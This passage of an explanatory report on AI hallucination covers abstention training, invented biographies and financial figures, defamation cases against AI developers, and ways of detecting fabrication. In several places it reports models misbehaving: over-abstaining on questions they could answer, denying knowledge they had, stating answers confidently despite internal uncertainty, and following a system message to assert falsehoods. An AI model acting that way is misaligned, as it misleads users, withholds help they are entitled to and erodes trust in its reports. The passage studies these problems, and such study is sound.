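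The effect can be large. *EchoSpec* used a penalty of only 0.1, so a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 9%. Within 50 steps of standard training, the model was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions. Removing the division by the standard deviation restored control over how often the model abstained.

Training can also fail to correct a model that abstains too much. If every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, and the group provides no signal for changing the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a "dynamical caveat" to the case for penalising errors. Training may be unable to produce the right behaviour even when the scoring rule favours it.

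Fine-tuning on examples has had mixed results too. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decide when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should answer more when the threshold is lower. The caution it learned was also easy to undo. At a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to at least 93%.

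*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success. It describes a single model trained to follow stated confidence targets without outside software to apply the threshold. The model's calibration was competitive with that of other methods, and it lost little general ability. The earlier failures therefore don't show that the goal is impossible.

### Unstated stakes, excess caution and the influence of leaderboards

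People who ask a chatbot for a birthday rarely say how much a wrong answer would matter. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use, but they argue that developers would struggle to agree on a hidden penalty and that no single model could be best under every possible one. They also suggest putting the scoring rule in the system message, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The company could then choose the penalty for its users, but this would work only if the model adjusts its answers to that penalty.

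Penalties can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer correctly. On MuSiQue, the hardest test that Wei and colleagues used, the three-way reward cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 76.7% to 5.3% but also cut its right answers from 7.9% to 3.6%. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" had a worse side effect, making a model abstain on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83% of them before. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 2.7%. Testing at several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would reveal this excess caution, because a model that always abstains comes last when errors carry no penalty.

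The argument is weakest where it links leaderboards to training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise test scores when they choose data, designs and training methods, but they give no direct evidence of how much this affects fabrication. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini, so developers do sometimes accept a lower score.

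Right-or-wrong scoring also can't be the only source of overconfidence. Moon found that when four families of open models went from fine-tuning on examples to training on preferences between replies, their confidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points relative to their accuracy. Preference training rewards the reply a judge prefers, which may not be the one that would score best on a test.

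## Invented claims about named people

When a model invents a person's whole biography rather than just a birthday, it can produce a dozen false details that are more believable because they fit together. Some invented biographies have included crimes that real people did not commit, and courts have begun to consider whether the models' developers are liable.

### How a false biography forms

The name "Ottokar Brennwald", made up for this example, suggests someone from a German-speaking country who was born well before 1950. The question "Who was Ottokar Brennwald?" also implies that he is dead and did something notable. From these clues, a model that has never read the name can still predict what kind of biography would follow it. The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained similarly predicted strangers' details from general patterns.

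The answer below is an illustration, not a real model's output.

| Sentence | What the model can infer | What it makes up |
|---|---|---|
| Ottokar Brennwald (1871–1943) was a Swiss botanist. | He spoke German, belonged to an older generation and had a notable career. | Both years, the country and the profession |
| He grew up in Winterthur and took his doctorate at the University of Zurich in 1896. | A Swiss scientist probably studied in Switzerland and finished at about 25. | The town, the university and the year |
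| In 1908 he became professor of botany at the University of Bern. | Biographies of scientists usually mention a post, often one taken up in middle age. | The post and the year |
| His main work was *Die Alpenflora des Berner Oberlandes* (1912). | A botanist in Bern might write in German about Alpine plants. | The book |

The model predicts each detail from the text so far, including the details it has already given. A birth in 1871 makes a doctorate in about 1896 likely. If the model had started with 1850, it would probably have put the doctorate in the 1870s. The two dates agree because one led to the other, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. The false dissertations attributed to Adam Kalai were consistent in the same way.

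Token probabilities can also be misleading because each one depends on the details already written. Suppose the model gives "Swiss" a probability of 40% and, after writing it, gives "Zurich" 60%. Zurich looks safer, but the model's probability for both together is only 24%. If a biography contains six details and each has a 50% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all six are right is less than 2%.

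In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, a test of model-written biographies, and found that claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than claims near the start. Early mistakes may lead to later ones, but biographies also tend to open with the best-known facts, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the increase comes from earlier errors.

### How often models get people wrong

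PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated on it far more often than the older o1. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming both are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
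|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The doubling from o1 to o3 attracted a lot of attention, but o3 also got more questions right. On these figures, it attempted an extra 29% of the questions, which added 12 percentage points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones. With one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, o1 would score 31 out of 100 and o3 would score 26. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge, and said that more research was needed to understand the cause.

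OpenAI later tested two open models on PersonQA. gpt-oss-120b hallucinated on 49% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 53%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models*. The same report gives 36% for o4-mini, not the 48% from April, so small differences between OpenAI's documents may mean little. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A hallucination table for GPT-5, which OpenAI published in October 2025, has results for SimpleQA but none for PersonQA.

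Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could find no further details of the test. Outsiders therefore can't tell how obscure the people in it are, or whether most questions ask for occupations, which a model can often guess, or for dates, which it can't.

FActScore is a public test that asks a model for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, splits each biography into short claims and checks them one at a time. In a 2025 OpenAI chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the error rates of seven models without web access range from 3.7% to 37.7%. Five of those models also appear in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, where the rates range from 1.0% to 5.7%. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* lists GPT-5 in its thinking mode at 1.0% and o3 at 5.7% with browsing.

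An error rate of 1% on this test doesn't measure how often a model is wrong about people with no Wikipedia page, because everyone in the test has one. Min and colleagues found in 2023 that every model they tested was less accurate about more obscure people.

How often models make mistakes also depends on the type of claim. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used FActScore to analyse models' mistakes. They extracted names, dates and numbers from claims, then calculated how often each type of detail appeared in a false claim. The rates were especially high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and man-made things. This method can attribute an error to the wrong detail. If a model gives someone the wrong job in 1998, the claim raises the error rate for dates even if the year is correct. Still, the result agrees with Li's finding that models get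 founding years wrong far more often than names.

### Shared names and reversed roles

Suppose a footballer and a judge have the same name, and the training text mentions the footballer nine times as often. A model asked about the name alone will probably describe the footballer. If the question says "the judge", the model may get the profession right and still give the footballer's birthplace.

This kind of mixture can be harder to catch than Brennwald's biography, because every detail may be true of somebody. A reader who searches for the name and birthplace together will find a page that seems to confirm the answer. A claim-by-claim test can miss the error for the same reason, unless the checker first establishes which person each claim is about.

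There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive ones, but recognition rates don't measure how often models mix people up. Qiu and colleagues list misattribution, in which a model gives one entity's attributes to another, as one of three main patterns of factual error, alongside wrong numbers and invented details. They did not count how many misattributions involved a shared name.

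A model can also link a person to the right event but give them the wrong role. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, said that ChatGPT had described him as convicted and jailed in a bribery scandal. Hood had actually exposed the scandal, according to yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes. Articles about a whistleblower contain the person's name close to words such as "bribery" and "guilty", so the association is real. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* showed that errors built on a real association are the hardest to detect from a model's internal activity.

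### People who do not exist

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that the site News-USA Today had quoted five people as EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF has no staff by those names. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another article quoting "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director. EFF has no executive director by that name either.

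EFF did not establish that a language model wrote these articles, but AI involvement is clearer in an earlier case. In September 2025, EFF described false quotations from two of its real employees on the site WinBuzzer, one with a link to an article the employee never wrote. The site's editor admitted using AI tools for research and citations and said he must have relied on them too much. Another outlet had quoted a Linh Nguyen as a privacy advocate at EFF, but nobody at EFF remembered such a colleague, and EFF could find no one of that name working in digital privacy.

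When asked to invent an expert, language models tend to reuse a few names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, with 30 prompts of each kind per version. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. GPT's most common name, "Elara Voss", reached at most 23%. Some names came in pairs. When asked for two people, Claude Sonnet 4 gave both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen 23% of the time.

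The most frequent names change between versions. Vasquez appeared in only 10% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model. "Sarah Chen", the first of the false EFF experts, also appears in up to 13% of Claude's replies. Many real people have that name, so one match doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the article.

The same names have spread into scholarly records. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, for papers from two journals that do not exist. They found 1,655 records with publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% were registered in March and April 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. The researchers had searched by journal, so they did not get this result by looking for her name. Whoever uploaded the papers chose the false dates, so the fraud was deliberate, and a model apparently supplied the authors'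 names. Each record has a DOI, a permanent identifier that scholarly databases collect automatically.

A model can repeat its typical names far more often than any name occurs in the real population. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. When nothing was done to vary the names, two characters drawn at random had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. Earlier research that they review attributes this repetition to post-training, partly because raters prefer familiar text. Researchers traced one open model's recurring name "Elias" and its lighthouse setting to 3,053 stories in the post-training data.

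Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banning the most common names led models to overuse other names, and that the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. A method that counted the names already used and chose among several suggestions reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%.

A language model can make up names in a fictional story without fabricating anything, because nobody presents those names as fact. Inventing a person to quote in a news article is fabrication. More varied names would make these inventions harder to spot, but they would still be false.

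### What courts and regulators have decided

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. In the United States, a public figure must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This test is hard to apply to a language model's output, because no person wrote or read the sentence before it appeared.

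**Walters v. OpenAI.** In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group while serving as its financial officer. The lawsuit was real, but it made no such accusation, and Walters had never held the post. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to yam News, the court found that Riehl had not believed the claim, that a reasonable reader in his position would not have either, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed. The court also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false.

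**Starbuck v. Google.** Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from August to October of that year. They included claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck alleges that the sources the AI gave were also invented. Google has not argued that any of the claims are true. According to PPC Land, a Google spokesperson said the lawsuit mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, that Google had addressed in 2023. All 22 outputs in the complaint are from 2025.

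In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware court must accept the complaint's allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so the ruling does not decide whether the claims were false or whether Google is liable. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but that decision came after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence about the warnings ChatGPT displayed. Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 outputs appeared. If so, he may be able to show knowledge, which Walters could not.

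Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on the AI's own answers, which allegedly included claims that it had given false statements about him to exactly 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people the company's executives disagree with. Adams would not rule out, before any evidence, that the system could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. But a language model doesn't normally have access to other users' conversations or its developers' intentions. An exact seven-digit figure in reply to a leading question is the kind of answer that models make up, so both claims may also be fabricated.

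Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025, after its AI falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta. Google's AI allegedly made the same false claim four times that month. By then, news reports about the Meta lawsuit had repeatedly mentioned Starbuck alongside the riot, so one system's fabrication may have led to another's, though nobody has established this.

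**Wolf River Electric v. Google.** Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says that an AI summary in Google's search results included the claim that the state's attorney general was suing it, which was untrue. Such summaries draw on web pages, so the system had documents to work from, unlike a chatbot answering from memory. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. The court did not consider whether the summary was defamatory, and yam News had found no later ruling by 15 November.

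Cai writes in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article for a privacy professionals' association, that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing hallucinations. The American cases offer little support for that so far. None of the five disputes that yam News reviewed, which also included the Meta settlement and Hood's complaint, had ended with a court awarding damages. But the companies may not have an easy defence. According to the legal discussion in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI-generated text.

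**European complaints.** The European Union's data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, even if an error damages no one's reputation. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb used this rule in a complaint against OpenAI to Norway's regulator, on behalf of a private citizen named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that Holmen murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. No source for the murder story has come to light. The correct details show that a false biography can combine facts about the person with guesses based on the name.

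An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. These are allegations in complaints, not findings by a regulator.

### Whether declining to answer reduces fabrication or hides it

A refusal to describe someone contains no false claims about them, so that person is better off. The refusal may or may not reflect a change in the model itself, depending on how the developer produced it.

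A filter on a name changes only what the user sees. After Hood's complaint, an older version of ChatGPT showed an error message when asked about him, according to yam News, while OpenAI corrected the description in a newer version. The filter blocked true claims about him as well as the false one, and a question about the scandal that left out his name might have bypassed the filter. OpenAI also accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers and decides them case by case.

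Training a model to abstain can change how it responds to names it has never seen. The model that Becker and colleagues trained without unknown facts declined about half of the requests for biographies and was more accurate in the rest. Some of that improvement may have come from skipping the most obscure people. The model still invented details in the biographies it wrote, since Wikipedia did not support 44% of the claims in them.

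Models can also start guessing again when the request changes. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions, but when told to guess, it answered nearly all of them, mostly wrongly. Moon's fine-tuned model lost most of its caution when simply asked for a short reply.

Removing personal information from the training text, which OpenAI says it does to some extent, protects privacy but could make fabrication worse. The model still learns what biographies look like, but it has fewer facts to put in them. Unless post-training teaches it to abstain, it will guess more often.

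A rule to decline questions about private people would also miss many of the cases above. It might have protected Holmen, but Walters, Starbuck and Hood were all public enough for a model to treat them as fair subjects. The rule would not have prevented the false EFF experts either. If a model invented them, it was probably writing an article that needed a quotation, not answering a question about a private person.

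## Invented financial figures

Numbers and dates were among the details models most often got wrong in biographies, and they make up most of a company's accounts. A model that describes a company's business correctly can still invent its revenue. It may also have learned enough about the company's size to make the invented figure believable.

### Why company figures are hard to recall

A revenue figure is specific to one company, period, currency and definition of revenue. An invented company, Tarnbrook Valves, might report revenue of $418 million for the financial year that ended in June 2023. Its revenue for the 2023 calendar year might be $431 million. The $418 million converts to about €399 million, and before discounts and returns it would be $440 million. If Tarnbrook then sells a division, its next annual report may restate the $418 million as $391 million so that readers can compare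 the remaining business from year to year.

The training text could therefore contain five figures for Tarnbrook's revenue in 2023, each correct under its own description. A model must have learned the description along with the number to give the right one. A user who asks for "2023 revenue" hasn't said which figure they want, so a test might mark a real figure as wrong.

Companies also report a new revenue figure each year, so Tarnbrook's name may appear next to "revenue" hundreds of times in the training text but next to any one year's figure only a few times. Famous bridges are similar, in that they can be much better known than their founding dates.

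### The right size with the wrong digits

Models often contain fairly accurate information about a company's size. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, had open models complete sentences about the finances of 1,986 US listed companies and compared the models' figures with estimates from a simple formula fitted to their internal states just before the answer. For Llama 3 8B, the written figures for total assets had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, and the estimates from internal states reached 0.93. For market value, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.91.

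A rank correlation measures whether a model puts companies in the right order, not whether its figures are exact. The formula also had an advantage because it learned from other companies' real figures. Even the written answers carried a lot of information about size, but they were much worse for less familiar measures. For the ratio of costs to revenue, the written figures had almost no correlation with the true ones (−0.03), while the estimates from internal states reached 0.61.

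Suppose a model has never learned Tarnbrook's 2024 revenue, which is $409 million, but can infer its rough size. Its estimate is a bell curve centred on $412 million with a standard deviation of $40 million, so it assigns a probability of about two-thirds to revenue between $372 million and $452 million. If that estimate is well calibrated, a more precise answer is less likely to be correct.

| Answer | Chance of being right |
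|---|---|
| $412 million, to the nearest million | 1% |
| $410 million, to the nearest ten million | 10% |
| Between $350 million and $475 million | 88% |

For Tarnbrook, only the first answer is wrong.

A model writes the figure piece by piece. If each digit is a separate token, the bell curve gives the first digit, 4, a probability of about 60%. After that, the second digit, 1, has a probability of 16%, and the third, 2, only 10%. The probability of writing all three is the product, about 1%. The first digit is a well-founded guess, but the last is almost random. The model is unlikely to stop early or give a range, because the annual reports and news stories it was trained on usually print a figure.

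### Why precision looks like knowledge

People face the same choice between a precise answer and a safe one. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since a coarse estimate is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference. The rankings fitted a model that adds the two qualities together, so extra precision can make up for some inaccuracy. A reader might therefore prefer "$412 million" to a broad range, even after learning that the true figure was $409 million.

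Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that researchers should judge estimates partly as communication between the person who makes them and the person who uses them. A range that is almost certain to contain the answer may be too wide to help anyone make a decision.

People under pressure to be informative struggle most when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer questions. Those with little knowledge often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified. When "don't know" was an option, people could use it instead of choosing between an uninformative answer and one they weren't confident in.

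Readers also have some reason to trust exact figures from other people. *Forecast Uncertainty and Forecast Precision*, a study of how investors react to analysts' forecasts, cites evidence that analysts who round their earnings forecasts tend to be less informed and make less effort than those who give precise ones. Precision doesn't indicate effort in a language model, which can write "$412.3 million" as easily as "about $400 million". None of these studies tested reactions to chatbots, but a reader who trusts a chatbot's exact figures as they would a person's will trust them too much.

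### Tests of revenue recalled from memory

The largest test of this kind is *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It asked models, without documents to consult, for the revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies in particular financial years from 1980 to 2022, a total of 197,011 questions. It counted a figure as right if it was within 10% of the one in a commercial database and as a hallucination if it was further away. It counted replies without a figure separately.

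Llama 3 70B was right about 54.17% of companies for 2017 but only 6.32% for 1995, although US companies' filings have been freely available online since about that time. The trend was similar among 430 companies that were listed throughout the period, so a changing mix of companies doesn't fully explain it. Accuracy also dipped for 2021 and 2022. Shah and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that people keep writing about a year's results long after it ends.

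A tolerance of 10% is generous. The model in the Tarnbrook example has never learned the figure, so if it always answers $412 million, its chance of passing depends heavily on the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Chance that the guess counts as right |
|---|---|
| Exact to the nearest million | 1% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 20% | 95% |

A figure from the wrong year can also count as correct under the tolerance. Apple's revenue was $265.6 billion in 2018, $260.2 billion in 2019 and $274.5 billion in 2020, so any of these figures would pass for any of the three years. Shah and colleagues repeated part of their analysis for GPT-4o with tolerances of 5% and 20% and found the same trends. That supports their comparisons between years and between companies, but it doesn't show how many of the answers counted as correct were exact.

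Models did better on larger companies but also gave more wrong figures about them. The table, calculated from the paper's regressions, shows how the odds of each outcome changed when a company's market value was ten times higher.

| Model | Odds of a right answer | Odds of a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 times as high | 1.8 times as high |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.7 times as high | 1.2 times as high |
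| GPT-4o mini | 3.6 times as high | 1.7 times as high |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 times as high | 1.1 times as high |

The shares of right and wrong figures can both rise with company size because the models gave a figure more often for large companies. Suppose Llama 3 70B gives a right figure for 20% of questions about small companies, a wrong one for 40% and none for the rest. With these odds, the shares for companies ten times larger would be about 41% right and 45% wrong. A user would see wrong figures slightly more often, but each figure would be more likely to be right.

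The paper's claim that models hallucinate more about recent years is weaker. For each year, Shah and colleagues divided the number of wrong figures by the number of failures, which include replies without a figure. For example, a model might give 54 right figures, 35 wrong ones and 11 replies without a figure for 2017, and 6 right figures, 47 wrong ones and 47 replies without a figure for 1995. Its hallucination rate would be 76% for 2017 and 50% for 1995, although it gave more wrong figures for 1995.

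The pattern also appears outside finance. The same researchers asked Llama 3 70B how many points Spanish football teams had won in past seasons. The model did better on recent seasons and on teams that finished nearer the top of the table, and its odds of being right were about 23 times higher for the first division than for the second.

All the models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates are out of date. The business scores in AA-Omniscience don't provide newer error rates, because Artificial Analysis publishes those scores only on a relative scale.

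### Share prices and economic statistics

Models can recall some figures exactly. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic statistics and market prices. Its average error for the unemployment rate from 1990 to September 2023 was 0.03 percentage points. For monthly changes in US employment over the last nine years of that period, its average error was 0.00%. That error rose to 97% for the months after its training data ended, so the earlier answers came from memory rather than forecasting skill. News reports around the world repeat these statistics every month, but few companies' accounts are repeated as often.

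Lopez-Lira and colleagues then asked for the month-end share prices of companies in five size groups. They set no tolerance and reported the average percentage error.

| | Smallest companies | Largest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1990–2023 | 24.7% | 11.3% |
| Average error, 2014–2023 | 15.2% | 3.2% |
| Right about whether the price had risen or fallen since the previous month, 2014–2023 | 49% | 80% |
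| Replies without a price, 2014–2023 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Replies without a price, after the training data ended | 67% | 47% |

For the smallest companies, GPT-4o got the direction of the monthly price change right no more often than chance. It seems to have learned roughly what the shares cost but not the price in a given month, yet it still gave a price 98% of the time. In all five company-size groups, its stated confidence had almost no correlation with how large its errors were for 2014–2023.

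GPT-4o's average error was 0.4% for Meta's share price but 36% for Apple's, although Apple is at least as famous. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point to Apple's longer history and the thinner coverage of older prices. Share splits may also contribute, because they can leave two rival values for the same day's price. When a company replaces each share with four, data sites usually restate an old price of $400 as $100. Apple split its shares several times in the period tested, and Meta never did. Nearly all of GPT-4o's error for Apple came from prices that were too low, as restated prices would be. When the prompt supplied the previous two months' prices, the error fell to 6%. This fits the share-split explanation, because those prices show which version to give, but the model could also have got close by repeating the last price.

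How well language models recall the share prices of prominent companies is weak evidence of how well they recall those of ordinary ones. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports average accuracy of 85% on questions about prices from January 2022 to June 2023, but its published examples concern companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Tesla.

### Figures that models recognise but say they don't know

A newer study, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that large models sometimes understate what they know about figures. It tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, central bank decisions and the share prices of 50 large companies. Where a fact had more than one value, the study used the figure first published and reversed later adjustments for share splits.

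For each numerical fact, a model chose among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. In a separate question, it had to say whether it knew the answer or was guessing. The researchers measured accuracy only on the central bank decisions and the numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. Random guessing would score about 27%.

| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't |
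|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The small Qwen model claimed to know most of the answers but did little better than chance. GPT-5 claimed to know less than it did, most of all on share prices, where it chose correctly 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the answers. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct one, $55.51.

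Such a denial isn't necessarily a mistake, because recognising $55.51 among four options is easier than producing it. Without the options, GPT-5 might have written a wrong price, which would have been worse than answering "I don't know". It also said it didn't know for essentially all the facts dated after its measured knowledge ended. Llama 3.3 70B, however, kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. The study doesn't include company accounts, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would be equally cautious about Tarnbrook's revenue.

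### Errors that remain when the model has the filing

A model does not need to recall a figure when a user or a retrieval system gives it the company's report. Tests such as FinanceBench, FinQA and FAITH therefore measure reading and calculation, and their scores are not comparable with scores for recall.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed 2,406 figures from sentences in the annual reports of 453 large US companies. They gave models the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences, and asked them to fill in each missing figure. Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. These scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept only figures that all three models had judged possible to work out.

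| What the missing figure required | Number of figures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one cell in a table | 1,606 | 92% | 91% | 35% |
| Comparing one item across periods or categories | 635 | 94% | 90% | 41% |
| Combining two items | 135 | 96% | 78% | 53% |
| Combining three or more items | 10 | 90% | 30% | 10% |

The last row covers too few figures to rank the models. The table leaves out Claude because its published scores by type imply an overall score of about 92%, not 95.6%.

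**Wrong unit or scale.** Gemini had the right number 97.8% of the time, so most of its errors involved a wrong or missing unit, such as a percent sign. Scale errors are more serious. If a table's heading gives the scale as millions, a model that misses it writes "$150" for $150 million. Zhang and colleagues estimate that correcting scale errors alone would raise Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

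A model can calculate a false figure from real ones if it takes a number from the wrong row or period. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (2026) found that a system that retrieved passages from financial reports did poorly on FinQA because it chose the wrong numbers for its calculations. It had particular trouble with percentages, because it had to decide which number to divide by. For example, Tarnbrook's revenue rose from a restated $391 million in 2023 to $409 million in 2024, an increase of 4.6%. Dividing the change by the 2024 figure gives 4.4%, and comparing 2024 revenue with the original 2023 figure of $418 million gives a fall of 2.2%.

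In one FAITH question, models had to work out how much an investment fund paid for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed part of the money. A table showed that an 18.1% share of the debt was $7.2 million, so the total debt was about $39.7 million. That left $22.4 million for the investors to pay, and the fund's 90% was $20.2 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got this answer.

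These errors are easier to check than figures a model gives from memory, because a reader can compare them with the report. FAITH excludes cases where the report lacks the figure, so it doesn't test whether models invent figures in those cases.

### How far revenue is an arbitrary fact

A company's size, industry and previous results narrow the range of plausible revenue figures, so revenue doesn't fully fit the arbitrary-facts model behind Theorem 3, and the theorem's numerical bound doesn't directly apply.

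But these clues help little with exact figures. A three-digit figure with 900 equally likely values contains about 9.8 bits of information. Tarnbrook's bell curve reduces that to about 7.4 bits, so a model that knows the company's rough size still has to memorise about three-quarters of the information. Without memorising it, the model's best guess is right about 1% of the time, compared with about 0.1% without the clues. A base model that samples from the whole curve, instead of always giving the most likely figure, would be right about 0.7% of the time.

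Even with better clues, most guesses would be wrong. If knowing last year's revenue halved the standard deviation to $20 million, the best guess to the nearest million would be right 2% of the time. For a company 100 times Tarnbrook's size, with the original proportional uncertainty, it would be right about once in 10,000 attempts. The last digit of a revenue figure is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, even though the first is partly predictable.

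Theorem 3 also concerns facts that are absent from the training text, which probably includes many listed companies' accounts. A private company that has never published its accounts fits the theorem better. A model might estimate such a company's revenue from its industry and number of employees, but any exact figure it gives is a guess.

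## Checks that catch invented answers, and what remains

A guessed revenue figure looks the same as a recalled one, so catching it requires some other sign that the model lacked the fact. That sign can come from the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, its answers when asked again, or its internal activity. None of these measures truth directly, so a model that has firmly learned something false can pass all of these checks. In that case, only outside evidence, such as a web search, will expose the error.

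### Confidence stated in words

The simplest check is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer and have software discard answers below a threshold. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words. It catches a fabrication only if the model states less confidence when it lacks the fact, which often doesn't happen. GPT-4o's stated confidence in share prices had almost no relation to the size of its errors. GPT-5 instead denied knowing prices that it could pick out of a list.

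In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Opus 5 that in a surprising number of cases the model stated an answer confidently despite internal signs that it was unsure.

A model's stated confidence can match its internal uncertainty without being calibrated. Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 July in 60% of attempts and as 15 June in the rest. If it states 60% confidence in 3 July, this matches its internal uncertainty, but if only 20% of such answers are right, the model is badly overconfident. The rewards that Damani and colleagues tested train calibration, because they compare stated confidence with whether the answer was right. They worked well on the kind of question used in training but only halved the error elsewhere.

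What a model states also depends on its instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow a system message telling it to make a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, when it judged the claim fairly harmless. A chatbot's confident tone can therefore come from instructions given by the company running it.

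### Token probability

Checking token probabilities requires no extra question, because the model computes them anyway. One common score is *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If the three tokens of a date have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the geometric mean is 0.71 and the perplexity is 1.41. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

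Another score, token entropy, also accounts for the tokens the model didn't write. Suppose it wrote a token with a probability of 50%. The other 50% could be on one other token or spread evenly over 50. The token's perplexity is 2 in both cases, but its entropy is 0.69 in the first and 2.65 in the second. The even spread is more typical of a guess at an arbitrary fact.

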